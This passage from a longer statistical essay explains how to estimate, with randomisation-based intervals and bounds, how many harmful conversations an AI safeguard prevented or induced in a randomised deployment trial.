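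Bowers and Hansen (2005), in *Attributing Effects in Cluster Randomized Trials and Observational Studies*, illustrate the method with asthma epidemics in New Orleans. Between 1957 and 1959, the city had epidemics on 32 of the 368 days when ships with soy cargo were in the harbour and on 33 of the other 727 days. Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.01. If the soy caused 16 of the 32 epidemic days, there would have been 16 epidemic days out of 368 without it, or 4.3%. This is close to the 4.5% on other days, so 16 is a plausible value. Repeating the test for other values gives a 95% interval of 5 to 24 days. The calculation assumes that the soy days were chosen at random, which is a strong assumption for shipping but holds in a safeguard trial because software randomises the deployment.

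In the running example, the developer adds the averted harms back to the safeguarded arm's 40.

| Assumed value of A | Safeguarded arm, had it lacked the safeguard | Arm without the safeguard | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 120 | below 0.000001 |
| 50 | 90 | 120 | 0.045 |
| 51 | 91 | 120 | 0.054 |
| 80 | 120 | 120 | 1 |
| 113 | 153 | 120 | 0.053 |
| 114 | 154 | 120 | 0.046 |

At the 5% level, the test rejects 50 and everything below it, and 114 and everything above it. That leaves 51 to 113.

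Rosenbaum points out that treated subjects with the same response are interchangeable in a trial without matching, so only the number of averted harms matters, not which conversations they belong to. The developer therefore needs only one test for each value of A.

### Why the correlation drops out

A small amount of algebra explains why the method works. Let S0 be the number of conversations, out of all 200,000, that would be harmful without the safeguard. The arm without the safeguard contains 120 of them, so the other S0 − 120 must be in the safeguarded arm. That arm actually had 40 harmful conversations. The net number averted there is the difference:

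A = (S0 − 120) − 40 = S0 − 160

The only unknown on the right is S0, which we can estimate from the trial. The arm without the safeguard is equivalent to a random draw of 100,000 balls from an urn containing S0 red balls, and 120 of the balls drawn were red. That count has a hypergeometric distribution that depends on S0 and the sizes of the arms, but not on what would have happened with the safeguard. At the 95% level, a count of 120 is compatible with values of S0 from 211 to 273. Subtracting 160 from each end gives the same range as before, 51 to 113.

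The calculation doesn't need to pair the two outcomes of a conversation, because it uses Y(0) for the unseen part and the count of 40 for the rest. In both the one-way and the two-way population from the first section, 240 of 200,000 conversations would be harmful without the safeguard, so S0 is 240 and, with the observed counts, A is 80.

Rosenbaum assumed monotonicity, which in his case means that the treatment never prevents the event it may cause. Ding and Miratrix derive the formula for A without that assumption and conclude that the inference is the same with or without it. The assumption affects only how the interval is interpreted. If the safeguard induces no harm, 51 to 113 is an interval for the number of harms it prevented in its arm. Otherwise, it is an interval for prevented harms minus induced ones. Wilson (2026), in *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*,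 calls monotonicity plausible in many circumstances but unnecessary for net effects.

Fisher's test of whether the safeguard changed any outcome also tests, with the same p-value, the hypothesis that A is zero, because A is zero exactly when S0 is 160. A developer who sees 120 against 40 can therefore reject the hypothesis that the prevented and induced harms in the safeguarded arm cancelled out.

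The bounds on A come almost entirely from random assignment. Wilson notes that the observed outcomes alone put hard limits on A, but for a safeguard those limits are too wide to be useful. At one extreme, the safeguard induced all 40 of the harmful conversations in its arm and prevented none, so A is −40. At the other, all 99,960 harmless conversations would have been harmful without the safeguard, so A is 99,960.

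### Converting the signs

Applying the published formulas to counts of harm requires care with signs. Ding and Miratrix code the good outcome, such as survival, as 1 and define the effect as Y(1) − Y(0). Their formula for the attributable effect is the two observed counts minus S0. With harmful outputs coded as 1, that gives 40 + 120 − 240 = −80, meaning the safeguard changed the number of harmful conversations in its arm by −80, or averted 80.

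The monotonicity assumption also reverses, from Y(1) ≥ Y(0) in Ding and Miratrix to Y(1) ≤ Y(0) for a safeguard. Like Ding and Miratrix, Wilson codes a success as 1. The variances need no conversion, because swapping 0 and 1 does not change how much an outcome varies.

### A moving target

Statisticians call the range from 51 to 113 a prediction interval rather than a confidence interval, because A depends on which conversations received the safeguard. Rosenbaum describes A as an unobserved random variable.

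*Inference on a New Class of Sample Average Treatment Effects* (Sekhon and Shem-Tov, 2017) gives an extreme example with four units, two of which receive the treatment. The treatment changes their outcomes by 1, −1, −100 and 100, so the average effect across all four is zero. The average effect on the treated units is 50.5 if the first and last are treated, and −50.5 if the other two are.

A varies much less in a safeguard trial. If the developer could repeatedly randomise the same 200,000 conversations, A would have a standard deviation of about 6 in the one-way population and 9 in the two-way population. Both the interval and A depend on the assignment, and the 95% guarantee means that in at least 95% of the possible assignments, the interval contains the value of A for that assignment.

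The spread of A itself therefore does depend on the correlation, yet the error in estimating A does not. The estimate is 120 − 40, and the true value is (S0 − 120) − 40. The safeguarded arm's 40 appears in both and cancels:

A − estimate = S0 − 2 × 120

If the safeguarded arm happens to contain many conversations in which the safeguard induces harm, its harm count rises, and the estimate and the true value of A fall by the same amount. The estimate's error therefore comes only from using the harm rate in the arm without the safeguard to guess how the safeguarded arm would have done without it.

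For arms of any size, Ding and Miratrix give the variance of this error as

(N × N1 / N0) × V0

where N is the number of conversations in the trial, N1 the number with the safeguard, N0 the number without it, and V0 the variance of Y(0). For a harm rate of 0.0012, V0 is 0.0012 × 0.9988. Multiplying by 200,000 gives a variance of about 240 and a standard deviation of 15.5. The 95% interval is then 80 ± 30, or 50 to 110, which is close to the exact 51 to 113.

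The approximation is worse when counts are small. Ding and Miratrix analyse accidents in which passengers ended up on the tracks of the London Underground, where some stations have a drainage pit below the rails. In stations with a pit, 18 of 32 people survived, compared with 5 of 21 in stations without one. The exact interval for the number of survivals attributable to the pits is 2 to 16. The approximate interval is 1.56 to 19.20, which includes 19 even though only 18 people survived in stations with a pit. A safeguard trial with a tenth of the traffic, and with 12 harmful conversations without the safeguard and 4 with it, would give an estimate of 8 averted harms and an exact interval of 0 to 20, so the result would be compatible with no averted harms.

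Grader errors also widen the interval, because false alarms add noise even when they cancel out of the estimate. For the previous section's flagged counts of 158 and 86, the same formula gives 72 ± 35 for the net number of flags averted.

Some developers will prefer to grade harm by severity rather than as present or absent. Sekhon and Shem-Tov show that the approximate method also works for severity scores, with V0 as the variance of the scores without the safeguard. They apply their methods to hundreds of online experiments averaging about 100 million observations each, so a deployment trial is not too large for them.

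If the question is how many harms the safeguard averted among the conversations that had it, then A is the answer, and only the assignment that took place matters. But if the developer wanted the average effect over all the traffic and settled for A because it was easier, one can fairly object that this approach avoids the missing correlation only by choosing a convenient target. Ding and Miratrix concede something like this when they write that letting the target vary "seemingly" avoids the problem, and that the analysis is then in some sense conditional on the assignment that took place.

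### Small rollouts, holdouts and assignment by user

The variance formula also applies when the arms are unequal. If the developer keeps only 10% of the 200,000 conversations as a holdout without the safeguard, the same harm rates give about 24 harmful conversations among those 20,000 and about 72 among the 180,000 with the safeguard. The estimate of A is nine times 24, minus 72, which is 144. Its margin of error is 91, because multiplying the holdout count by nine also multiplies its noise by nine.

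An early rollout stage reverses the proportions, and with 10% of the traffic in the safeguarded arm, A is about 16, give or take 10. The margin is 63% of the estimate in both this design and the small-holdout design, compared with 38% when the arms are equal. For a fixed amount of traffic, an even split gives the best relative precision. A developer with a small holdout can still estimate how many harms the safeguard averted, but needs more traffic to do so precisely.

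The urn calculation assumes that the software assigned each conversation separately. If it assigned whole users, the simplest solution is to let each ball in the urn represent a user, with red balls for users who had at least one harmful conversation. The exact method then applies unchanged.

A developer who assigns users but counts conversations needs the variance correction from the previous section. In that section's example of 40,000 users, the factor of 1.8 widens the approximate interval from 80 ± 30 to 80 ± 41. This correction also uses a correlation, but the developer can measure it. All of a user's conversations run on the same system, so the developer can use the arm without the safeguard to estimate how harmful outputs cluster by user.

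Hansen and Bowers (2009), in *Attributing Effects to a Cluster-Randomized Get-Out-the-Vote Campaign*, handle a harder case of this kind. In a campaign before the November 1998 US election, Alan Gerber and Donald Green randomised who would receive phone calls, visits and mailings. Callers reached only about a third of the people they were meant to phone. Gerber and Green used statistical models to handle some of the complications, and a later analysis with a different model reached the opposite of their central conclusion. Hansen and Bowers show that neither model is necessary. They attribute votes to the campaign with methods in the tradition of Fisher and Neyman. This is encouraging for safeguard trials, which have their own complications, such as filters that time out and never screen a response.

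### The harms the other arm would have been spared

The same argument works for the arm without the safeguard. Let A0 be the net number of harmful conversations that arm would have been spared if it had had the safeguard, and let S1 be the number of all 200,000 conversations that would be harmful with it. The safeguarded arm contains 40 of these, so the other arm must contain S1 − 40. That arm actually had 120 harmful conversations, so

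A0 = 120 − (S1 − 40) = 160 − S1

The safeguarded arm's count of 40 is a hypergeometric draw whose only unknown parameter is S1. It is compatible with values of S1 from 64 to 100, which puts A0 between 60 and 96. The estimate of A0 has an approximate variance of (N × N0 / N1) × V1, where V1 is the variance of Y(1). With a harm rate of 0.0004, the variance is about 80, and the approximate interval for A0 is 80 ± 18.

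The developer can therefore estimate what the safeguard would have done for the arm that lacked it (A0) more precisely than what it did for the arm that had it (A). To estimate A, the developer uses the count of 120 from the arm without the safeguard to estimate what would have happened in the other arm without it. To estimate A0, the developer extrapolates from the count of 40 in the arm with the safeguard. The chance error in each count carries over to the estimate. For rare events, this error grows with the square root of the count, so the interval for A is wider by a factor of √(120/40), or about 1.7. The gap is larger for more effective safeguards.

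Both intervals differ from the interval for the average effect, which in the running example is about 55 to 105 by the standard method. According to Sekhon and Shem-Tov, the epidemiologist James Robins emphasised in 1988 that a confidence interval for the average effect does not have the right coverage for the effect on the treated or on the untreated. For binary outcomes, the variance formulas that do not use the correlation come from the same work, and Sekhon and Shem-Tov extend them to other outcomes.

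The interval from 55 to 105 is too narrow for A, and an interval built that way would contain A in only about 89% of assignments instead of 95%. For A0, it is about 40% wider than necessary. A developer who reports how many harms the safeguard averted in its arm should use the interval made for that purpose, even though the estimate is 80 either way.

Sekhon and Shem-Tov find the opposite pattern in a study of 50 shoe workers exposed to benzene and 20 unexposed residents of the same area. Compared with their interval for the average effect, the interval for the effect on the exposed workers is 27% shorter and the interval for the unexposed residents is 55% longer. The exposed group's outcomes vary more. A harmful exposure typically makes bad outcomes more common and more variable, while a working safeguard makes them rarer. So there is less uncertainty about the effect benzene had on the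 exposed workers than about the effect it would have on the unexposed residents, and the reverse holds for the safeguard.

A and A0 sum to the total effect over all 200,000 conversations, which is fixed. In *Randomization inference for treatment effects on a binary outcome*, Rigdon and Hudgens (2015) combine the intervals for A and A0 into an exact interval for the average effect. Wilson adapts this method to matched pairs.

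### What a net count leaves open

A is a total for one arm of one trial, so it does not settle what the safeguard did in any particular conversation. Robins came to causal inference through a similar question about individual cases. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) recounts that he testified in workers' compensation cases, where he regularly faced the question of whether it was "more probable than not" that chemicals at work had caused a worker's illness or death. An interval for the number of cases attributable to the chemicals does not answer that question for any one worker. For the same reason, a user who received a harmful response from the safeguarded system cannot learn from A whether the safeguard caused it.

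A applies only to the traffic in the trial. The interval from 51 to 113 would be just as valid if the developer had run the trial during a week of unusually hostile traffic, so using it to predict next month's harms requires assuming that the traffic will be similar.

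## How much does the correlation change the interval for the average effect?

In the running example, the estimated average effect is 80 harms averted per 100,000 conversations. The outcome correlation affects the precision of this estimate, but the standard method ignores the correlation and gives a standard error of 12.6. The true standard error is between 8.9 and 10.9, depending on how many harms the safeguard induces.

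### Neyman's variance

Neyman worked out how much the difference between the arms would vary if the same units went through the random assignment again and again:

variance = V0/N0 + V1/N1 − Vd/N

V0 and V1 are the variances of Y(0) and Y(1) across all the conversations, and Vd is the variance of the individual effects, Y(0) − Y(1). N0 and N1 are the sizes of the arms without and with the safeguard. On the scale of harms per 100,000, V0/N0 is 120 and V1/N1 is 40, so their sum is 160, and its square root is 12.6.

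The variance of the effects is subtracted because of how each type of conversation changes the difference between the two harm counts. With equal arms and rare harms, assigning a harmful conversation is almost like tossing a coin. A conversation that is harmful under both conditions adds a harm to whichever arm it lands in, so it moves the difference up or down by 1. A prevented harm adds 1 to the difference if it lands in the arm without the safeguard and 0 otherwise. The counts below are for all 200,000 conversations, so they are twice those in the first section.

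| Type | Contribution to the difference | Variance of the contribution | One-way population | Two-way population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful under both conditions | +1 or −1 | 1 | 80 | 0 |
| Prevented harm | +1 or 0 | 1/4 | 160 | 240 |
| Induced harm | 0 or −1 | 1/4 | 0 | 80 |
| Total variance | | | 120 | 80 |

Without the subtraction, Neyman's formula gives 160 for both populations. Vd/N is therefore 40 in the one-way population and 80 in the two-way population.

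The developer can estimate V0 from one arm and V1 from the other, but not Vd, which depends on both outcomes of the same conversation. Analysts usually leave Vd/N out. A variance cannot be negative, so leaving it out can only make the standard error too large, which statisticians call conservative.

As Ding and Dasgupta point out, leaving the term out gives the right standard error only if every unit has the same effect. When outcomes are 0 or 1, that means the safeguard changes nothing, prevents a harm in every conversation or induces one in every conversation. An average effect of 80 per 100,000 rules out all three, so a standard error of 12.6 must be too large. Assuming a correlation of 1, as Neyman advised, would give 12.2, while the highest possible correlation, 0.58, gives 10.9.

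### The same variance in terms of induced harms

Binary outcomes make it possible to write Vd in terms of a single unknown, the number of induced harms I. The individual effect is 1 for a prevented harm, −1 for an induced harm and 0 for everything else. Its square is 1 for both prevented and induced harms, so the average square is (P + I)/N. Writing d for the average effect, p0 − p1, we have P = Nd + I, which makes the average square d + 2I/N. Subtracting the square of the average gives

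Vd = d(1 − d) + 2I/N

and Neyman's variance becomes

variance = V0/N0 + V1/N1 − d(1 − d)/N − 2I/N²

This formula leaves out a factor of N/(N − 1), which makes no practical difference here. Ding and Miratrix derive the formula and use I as a sensitivity parameter, repeating the analysis for several values of I. In the running example, d(1 − d)/N is 40 and 2I/N² is I/2, so the variance is 120 − I/2.

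| Induced harms in the whole trial | Outcome correlation | Standard error | 95% interval per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored (Neyman) | – | 12.6 | 55 to 105 |
| 0 | 0.58 | 10.9 | 59 to 101 |
| 40 | 0.29 | 10.0 | 60 to 100 |
| 80 | about 0 | 8.9 | 62 to 98 |

The last row is the two-way population.

The interval for I = 0 is the widest of those that use the formula, because each induced harm lowers the variance. The harm rates are fixed, so each induced harm comes from a swap described in the first section. The swap removes a conversation that was harmful under both conditions, which contributed 1 to the variance, and adds a prevented harm and an induced harm, which together contribute 1/2.

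A developer can therefore set I to zero without believing in monotonicity, and the interval will still be wide enough if the safeguard does induce harms. Ding and Dasgupta prove that no smaller variance is guaranteed to be large enough without further assumptions. Setting I to zero is cautious only for calculating this interval, since it is the most optimistic assumption about how many harms the safeguard induces.

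The improvement needs no extra data or assumptions, but it is modest. It cuts the estimated variance by 25% in the running example, and by 32% in an example from Ding and Dasgupta with 15 successes among 20 treated units and 5 among 20 untreated ones.

They also warn that the correction can make the variance too small in small trials. If a safeguard does nothing and each arm has about 12 harmful conversations, the right correction is zero. But the two counts will usually differ by chance, so the formula subtracts about 8% of the variance on average. The correction also applies only to the conversations in the trial. A developer who treats them as a random sample of wider traffic should use 12.6.

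### The London Underground data again

Ding and Miratrix apply the formula to the London Underground accidents from the previous section. They treat the data as a randomised experiment, although the accidents were not randomly assigned to stations with or without a drainage pit. They vary the counterpart of I, the number of people who would have survived without a pit but died with one. They estimate that a pit raises the chance of survival by 32 percentage points.

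| People who would die only with a pit | 95% interval, percentage points | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored (Neyman) | 7.2 to 57.7 | 50.5 |
| 0 | 10.6 to 54.3 | 43.7 |
| 2 | 11.9 to 53.0 | 41.1 |
| 5 | 14.1 to 50.8 | 36.7 |

The interval for the pits' average benefit narrows as we assume they would kill more people. The previous section's interval for the attributable effect, 2 to 16 survivals, is the same in every row.

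Ding and Miratrix stop at 5 because they consider a negative correlation implausible, and independent outcomes would give about 5. The survival rates alone would allow up to 12, which would narrow the interval to about 21 to 44 points. In the running example, ruling out negative correlations makes almost no difference, because I is already almost at its maximum of 80 when the outcomes are independent.

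Ding and Miratrix prefer to show the results for each value of I rather than average over a prior distribution, because the data contain too little information about I to correct a badly chosen prior. This seems the better choice for a safeguard too, especially if the person choosing the prior also built the safeguard.

### Exact intervals

All the intervals for the average effect so far rely on a normal approximation, which is poor when harms are few. In *Fast Algorithms for Exact Confidence Intervals in Randomized Experiments with Binary Outcomes*, Zhang (2026) simulated trials in which the treatment had no effect and 8% of units had the outcome. The standard 95% interval contained the true effect in only 88% of trials with 50 units (four with the outcome), compared with 94% of trials with 1,000 units (80 with the outcome). The running example has 160 harmful conversations, so the approximation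 should work well, but a trial with only four would need an exact method.

Rigdon and Hudgens proposed two exact methods that assume nothing about the correlation. One combines the previous section's prediction intervals for A and A0, whose sum is the total effect. If each interval misses its target in at most 2.5% of assignments, both contain their targets in at least 95%, however their errors are related.

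In the running example, the 97.5% intervals are 47 to 118 for A and 57 to 98 for A0. Adding the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives an interval of 104 to 216 for the total effect over 200,000 conversations, or 52 to 108 per 100,000. This interval is about 13% wider than Neyman's.

Adding two 95% intervals instead would be a mistake. Wilson cites an example from Rigdon and Hudgens with nine units, four of them treated, in which the combined interval contains the true value only 92% of the time.

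### Searching every possible table

Rigdon and Hudgens's other method tests each possible value of the average effect. For each value, it applies a randomisation test to every table of the four counts B, P, I and C that has that average effect and could have produced the observed data. The value stays in the interval if at least one table passes.

Searching the tables can give a shorter interval in small trials. *Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome* (Li and Ding, 2015) compares the methods on a trial with 20 units, in which 6 of 10 treated units and 4 of 10 untreated units succeed. Combining prediction intervals gives a total effect between −6 and 12 successes, while searching the tables gives −4 to 10.

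The drawback is that the number of tests grows with the fourth power of the number of units, reaching about 10²¹ for 200,000 conversations. Li and Ding reduce this to the square of the number of units in two steps. First, they derive a simple inequality that shows whether a table could have produced the data. Second, they prove that, for a fixed number of units with the outcome under both conditions, the smallest passing count of one type with differing outcomes never falls as the count of the opposite type rises. The search therefore doesn't have to restart from zero for each count. In the 20-unit example, this cuts the number of tests from 1,225 to 308 without changing the interval.

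Aronow, Chang and Lopatto (2023), in *Fast computation of exact confidence intervals for randomized experiments with binary outcomes*, give an algorithm that reduces the number of tests further. The number is proportional to N log N when the arms are equal in size, which is roughly 3.5 million for 200,000 conversations, and to N² when they are not.

Zhang considers trials that assign each unit by a separate coin toss, as many online platforms do. The test depends on a sum of independent coin tosses like those in the table of contributions above. Zhang proves that the most spread-out sum, which is the hardest to reject, comes from one of at most two tables. The search needs no more than 8 log₂ N tests, or about 140 for a trial the size of the running example.

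This speed does not help when harms are rare, because the interval is far too wide. The search includes any table that could have produced the data, however unlikely that would have been. One such table has about 50,000 prevented and 50,000 induced harms. To produce the observed counts, random assignment would have had to put all the prevented harms in the safeguarded arm and all the induced ones in the other. The true harm rate would be about 25% under either condition, although the observed rates were 0.12% and 0.04%.

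The randomisation test does not reject this table because it uses only the difference between the arms, not the harm rates. The table gives the difference a standard error of about 112 per 100,000, so the interval for the average effect runs from about −140 to 300. This interval includes zero even though Fisher's test strongly rejects the hypothesis of no effect. With coin-toss assignment, the interval widens to about −360 to 520.

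The problem is milder in Zhang's simulations. With 1,000 units and an outcome rate of 8%, the exact interval is twice as wide as the standard one. Combining prediction intervals, the simpler of Rigdon and Hudgens's two methods, avoids the problem because each arm's count limits how high the harm rate can be. It is therefore much better for safeguards against rare harms.

### Matched pairs

A developer can also pair similar users or prompts before assigning them. A pair could be two users with similar histories of flagged requests, or two conversations that open with nearly the same prompt. The developer then tosses a coin to choose which member of each pair gets the safeguard. If the members of a pair have a similar risk of harm, less of the difference between the arms should be due to chance.

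Zhang's method also works for matched pairs, but it requires solving small optimisation problems. Wilson replaces these with a formula and illustrates it with 1,000 pairs.

| Result within the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Neither unit succeeds | 800 |
| Both succeed | 100 |
| Only the treated unit succeeds | 70 |
| Only the untreated unit succeeds | 30 |

The estimated effect is (70 − 30)/1,000, or 4 percentage points. Wilson uses McNemar's test to check whether the treatment had any net effect on the treated units. The test is based on the pairs in which exactly one unit would succeed without treatment. A coin toss decided which unit in each pair was treated, so the unit that would succeed without treatment should be the treated one in about half of these pairs.

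If the treatment changed nothing for anyone, there are 100 pairs in which exactly one unit would succeed, and that unit was treated in 70 of them. The chance of 70 or more is about 0.00004. But the net effect would also be zero if the treatment caused 100 successes and prevented 100 others.

In the pattern hardest to reject, the treatment caused the treated unit's success in all 100 pairs where both units succeeded, and prevented its success in 100 of the pairs where neither did. Without treatment, exactly one unit would then have succeeded in 300 pairs, and that unit would have been the treated one in 170 of them. The chance of 170 or more is 0.012, so the test still rejects a net effect of zero or less at the 5% level. Wilson proves that no other pattern is harder to reject, so one calculation replaces a search through 114,101 patterns.

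Repeating the test for other values gives a 95% prediction interval of 6 to 70 for the net successes the treatment caused among the treated units, and one of 5 to 79 for those it would have caused among the untreated units. Combining the two intervals by Rigdon and Hudgens's method gives a 90% interval of 0.55 to 7.45 percentage points for the average effect.

The textbook interval for matched pairs, about 2.4 to 5.6 points, is less than half as wide. Wilson traces the difference to three causes. Testing hypotheses about potential outcomes widens the interval by about 20%, allowing the treatment to prevent successes as well as cause them adds 46%, and combining two prediction intervals adds another 19%.

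When the treatment can have effects in both directions, we can't tell how well matched the pairs are. This explains the 46%, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that induced harms make the interval narrower. The 100 pairs in which both units succeeded look like good matches, but if the treatment caused the treated unit's success, that unit would have failed without it, whereas the other unit succeeded without it. Wilson's interval has to allow for this possibility to be valid for every pattern of effects.

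Pairing is therefore much less useful than one might hope. When successes are the rarer outcome, as here, Wilson's interval depends only on the total number of successes in each arm (170 and 130), so better matching does not narrow it. For an unpaired trial with the same totals, Rigdon and Hudgens's combination would give a slightly narrower 90% interval, about 0.9 to 7.1 points. For 100,000 pairs with the harm counts of the running example, Wilson's method and the unpaired method both give 52 to 108 per 100,000.

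Pairing does help a developer who is willing to use the textbook interval. If both conversations were harmful in 20 of the 100,000 pairs, the standard error would fall from 12.6 to about 11. But random pairing would produce a pair with two harmful conversations only about once in 20 trials of this size, so to get 20 such pairs in one trial, the developer would need to be very good at predicting which conversations will be harmful.

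Another option is to randomise separately within larger groups of similar units. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) states that the usual variance estimate in these trials can be "excessively" conservative for a fixed population, and that a less conservative estimate exists.

### When the correlation matters more

In the running example, Neyman's standard error is at most about 1.4 times the true one. With equal arms and uncorrelated outcomes, the true variance is exactly half of what Neyman's method gives, so the standard errors differ by a factor of the square root of 2. A negative correlation would make this factor larger, but when harms are rare the correlation can barely fall below zero.

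The factor is usually smaller when the arms are unequal. With the same harm rates, it is at most 1.07 if 10% of the traffic is a holdout without the safeguard, and at most 1.2 if only 10% of the traffic has the safeguard. The exception is a near-perfect safeguard. For example, if the safeguard prevented all harm and 10% of the traffic had it, Neyman's standard error would be about 3.2 times too large. But I = 0 in that case, so the formula that assumes I = 0 would correct the whole error.

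The correlation can be more negative when outcomes are common. In the London Underground data, the factor could be as high as 2.1. In the extreme case, half of all conversations are harmful under each condition and the safeguard reverses every outcome. A trial with equal arms would then find a difference of exactly zero however the conversations were assigned, so the true standard error would be zero, but Neyman's standard error would still be positive.

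In all these cases, ignoring the correlation makes the interval too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow. Ignoring the clustering of conversations by user makes the interval too narrow, by a factor of about 1.3 in the earlier example of 40,000 users, so a developer with limited time should deal with the clustering first.

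## How many harms did the safeguard prevent, and how many did it cause?

Per 100,000 conversations in the running example, the safeguard prevented between 80 and 120 harms and caused between 0 and 40. The one-way population from the first section gives the low end of both ranges, and the two-way population gives the high end. The outcome correlation changed the standard error of the average effect by a modest factor, but here it determines whether the safeguard caused no harms or 40, which is half its net reduction of 80.

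### One unknown cell

Suppose for now that the estimated harm rates are exactly right, and let I be the number of induced harms per 100,000 conversations. With the safeguard, 40 conversations are harmful. The safeguard induced I of these, so the other 40 − I are harmful with or without it. Without the safeguard, 120 are harmful. Subtracting the 40 − I that are harmful either way leaves 80 + I prevented harms. The rest of the table follows from the totals.

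| Per 100,000 conversations | Harmful with the safeguard | Harmless with the safeguard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful without the safeguard | 40 − I | 80 + I | 120 |
| Harmless without the safeguard | I | 99,880 − I | 99,880 |
| Total | 40 | 99,960 | 100,000 |

No cell can be negative, so I is between 0 and 40, and the number of prevented harms is between 80 and 120. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, fill in the same kind of table for an imaginary aspirin trial in which 30% of patients recover with the drug and 12% without it, so between 18% and 30% of patients must be people who recover only if they take aspirin.

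For any two harm rates, the shares of conversations with prevented and induced harms satisfy

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ P/N ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ I/N ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

These are Fréchet bounds. They reflect how much the conversations that are harmful without the safeguard can overlap with those that are harmful with it. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) shows that such bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further data or assumptions.

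When harms are rare and the safeguard helps on average, the ranges for prevented and induced harms are each as wide as the harm rate with the safeguard. A more effective safeguard therefore gives narrower ranges. If it reduced harmful conversations from 120 to 4 per 100,000, it prevented between 116 and 120 harms per 100,000. If the rate stayed at 120, the safeguard might have prevented 120 harms and induced 120 others, or done nothing.

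In the running example, the safeguard could have caused anywhere from none to all of the 40 harmful conversations in the safeguarded arm. Reading the transcripts may give some hints, but a transcript does not show what the system without the safeguard would have written. Information about prompts and users can sometimes narrow the range.

### Why ruling out negative correlations hardly helps

The outcome correlation is lowest when no conversation is harmful under both conditions and highest when the safeguard induces no harm. For rare harms and a safeguard that helps on average, its limits are approximately

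lowest ρ ≈ −√(p0 × p1)

highest ρ ≈ √(p1/p0)

In the running example, the lower and upper limits are −0.0007 and 0.58. The upper limit depends only on the ratio of the two harm rates, so it would stay the same if both rates were ten times lower, but the lower limit would move closer to zero.

Ding and Miratrix assumed that the correlation is not negative for the London Underground data. The same assumption seems plausible for safeguards, since a user who asks for instructions for a weapon is more likely than most to get a harmful answer from either system. The assumption lowers the upper bound on induced harms by the fraction p0, from p1 to p1 × (1 − p0). The bound therefore falls by 60% if 60% of conversations are harmful without the safeguard, but by only 0.12% if 0.12% are.

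| Harm rates without and with the safeguard | Possible correlation | Most induced harms per 100,000 | Most if the correlation is not negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | −0.61 to 0.41 | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| 6% and 2% | −0.04 to 0.57 | 2,000 | 1,880 |
| 0.12% and 0.04% | −0.0007 to 0.58 | 40 | 39.95 |

Two rare events almost never coincide by chance, so independent outcomes look nearly the same as outcomes that never coincide. In the running example, ruling out negative correlations excludes only populations in which fewer than 0.05 conversations per 100,000 are harmful under both conditions.

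Even a strong association between harm with the safeguard and harm without it rules out little of the range. Suppose a conversation that is harmful with the safeguard is 100 times as likely as the average conversation to be harmful without it. Its chance of being harmful without the safeguard is then 12%, so about 5 of the 40 would have been harmful anyway and the safeguard induced the other 35. The correlation between the two outcomes is only 0.07. For the number of induced harms to fall to 20, that ratio would have to be more than 400. It may well be that high, because a few kinds of request probably account for most harmful outputs, but a developer needs evidence for it.

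Finding the exact counts requires even stronger assumptions. In *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, Shahn and Madigan (2025) propose a method that uses background information about the units, but argue that its assumptions could hold exactly only in unusual settings.

### Would the safeguard have stopped this particular harm?

Without the safeguard, 120 of every 100,000 conversations contain a harmful response. The safeguard would have made between 80 and 120 of these harmless, so the chance that it would have prevented the harm in a randomly chosen one is at least 80/120, or two thirds. Similar divisions give a range for each of the four results a developer can observe.

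| Observed result | Question about the other condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful without the safeguard | Would the safeguard have prevented the harm? | 67% to 100% |
| Harmful with the safeguard | Did the safeguard induce the harm? | 0% to 100% |
| Harmless with the safeguard | Did the safeguard prevent a harm? | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| Harmless without the safeguard | Would the safeguard have induced a harm? | 0% to 0.04% |

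For the second row, the two harm rates can neither support nor rule out a user's suspicion that the safeguard caused the harm.

Tian and Pearl call the probability in the first row the probability of necessity. It is the chance that an event would not have happened without some exposure, given that both the exposure and the event occurred. Here the exposure is running without the safeguard. Without confounding, which random assignment takes care of, they show that

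probability of necessity ≥ 1 − 1/RR

where RR is the relative risk, p0/p1. The relative risk in the running example is 3, which gives two thirds again. The upper bound is below 100% only if the two harm rates add up to more than 1, so it is never informative for rare harms.

The probability of necessity exceeds one half whenever the relative risk exceeds 2. Courts have often used that threshold to decide whether an exposure "more probably than not" caused a claimant's illness. Tian and Pearl consider this practice conservative because the true probability may be higher than the bound.

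A relative risk below 2 does not make it unlikely that the safeguard would have stopped a given harm. Suppose a weaker safeguard cut the number of harmful conversations from 120 to 80. The relative risk would be 1.5, and the chance that the safeguard would have stopped a given harm could be anywhere from one third to 100%. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, warn against concluding from a relative risk below 2 that causation is improbable, and cite a 1989 paper by James Robins and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland on this point.

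Some courts make the opposite mistake and reject such evidence altogether. In a case about smoking and lung cancer, South Korea's Supreme Court held that a statistical link does not establish what caused an individual's disease if other risk factors could have caused it. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, objects that the court confused proof that causation is probable with proof that it is certain. If smokers are 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, the probability that smoking caused a randomly chosen smoker's lung cancer is at least 95%.

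Two thirds is a lower bound on the chance that the safeguard would have stopped a harmful conversation chosen at random from the arm without it. The chance may be close to zero for a particular conversation, such as one the developer knows came from an expert who gets past every filter.

### Excess harms and contributing causes

Epidemiologists have long used 1 − 1/RR under names such as "attributable fraction", often treating it as the probability of causation. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (2005) calls a closely related confusion a common fallacy. Tian and Pearl show that the fraction equals the probability of necessity if there is no confounding and monotonicity holds. Random assignment ensures there is no confounding, but not that monotonicity holds. If the safeguard causes some harms, monotonicity fails and the fraction is only a lower bound.

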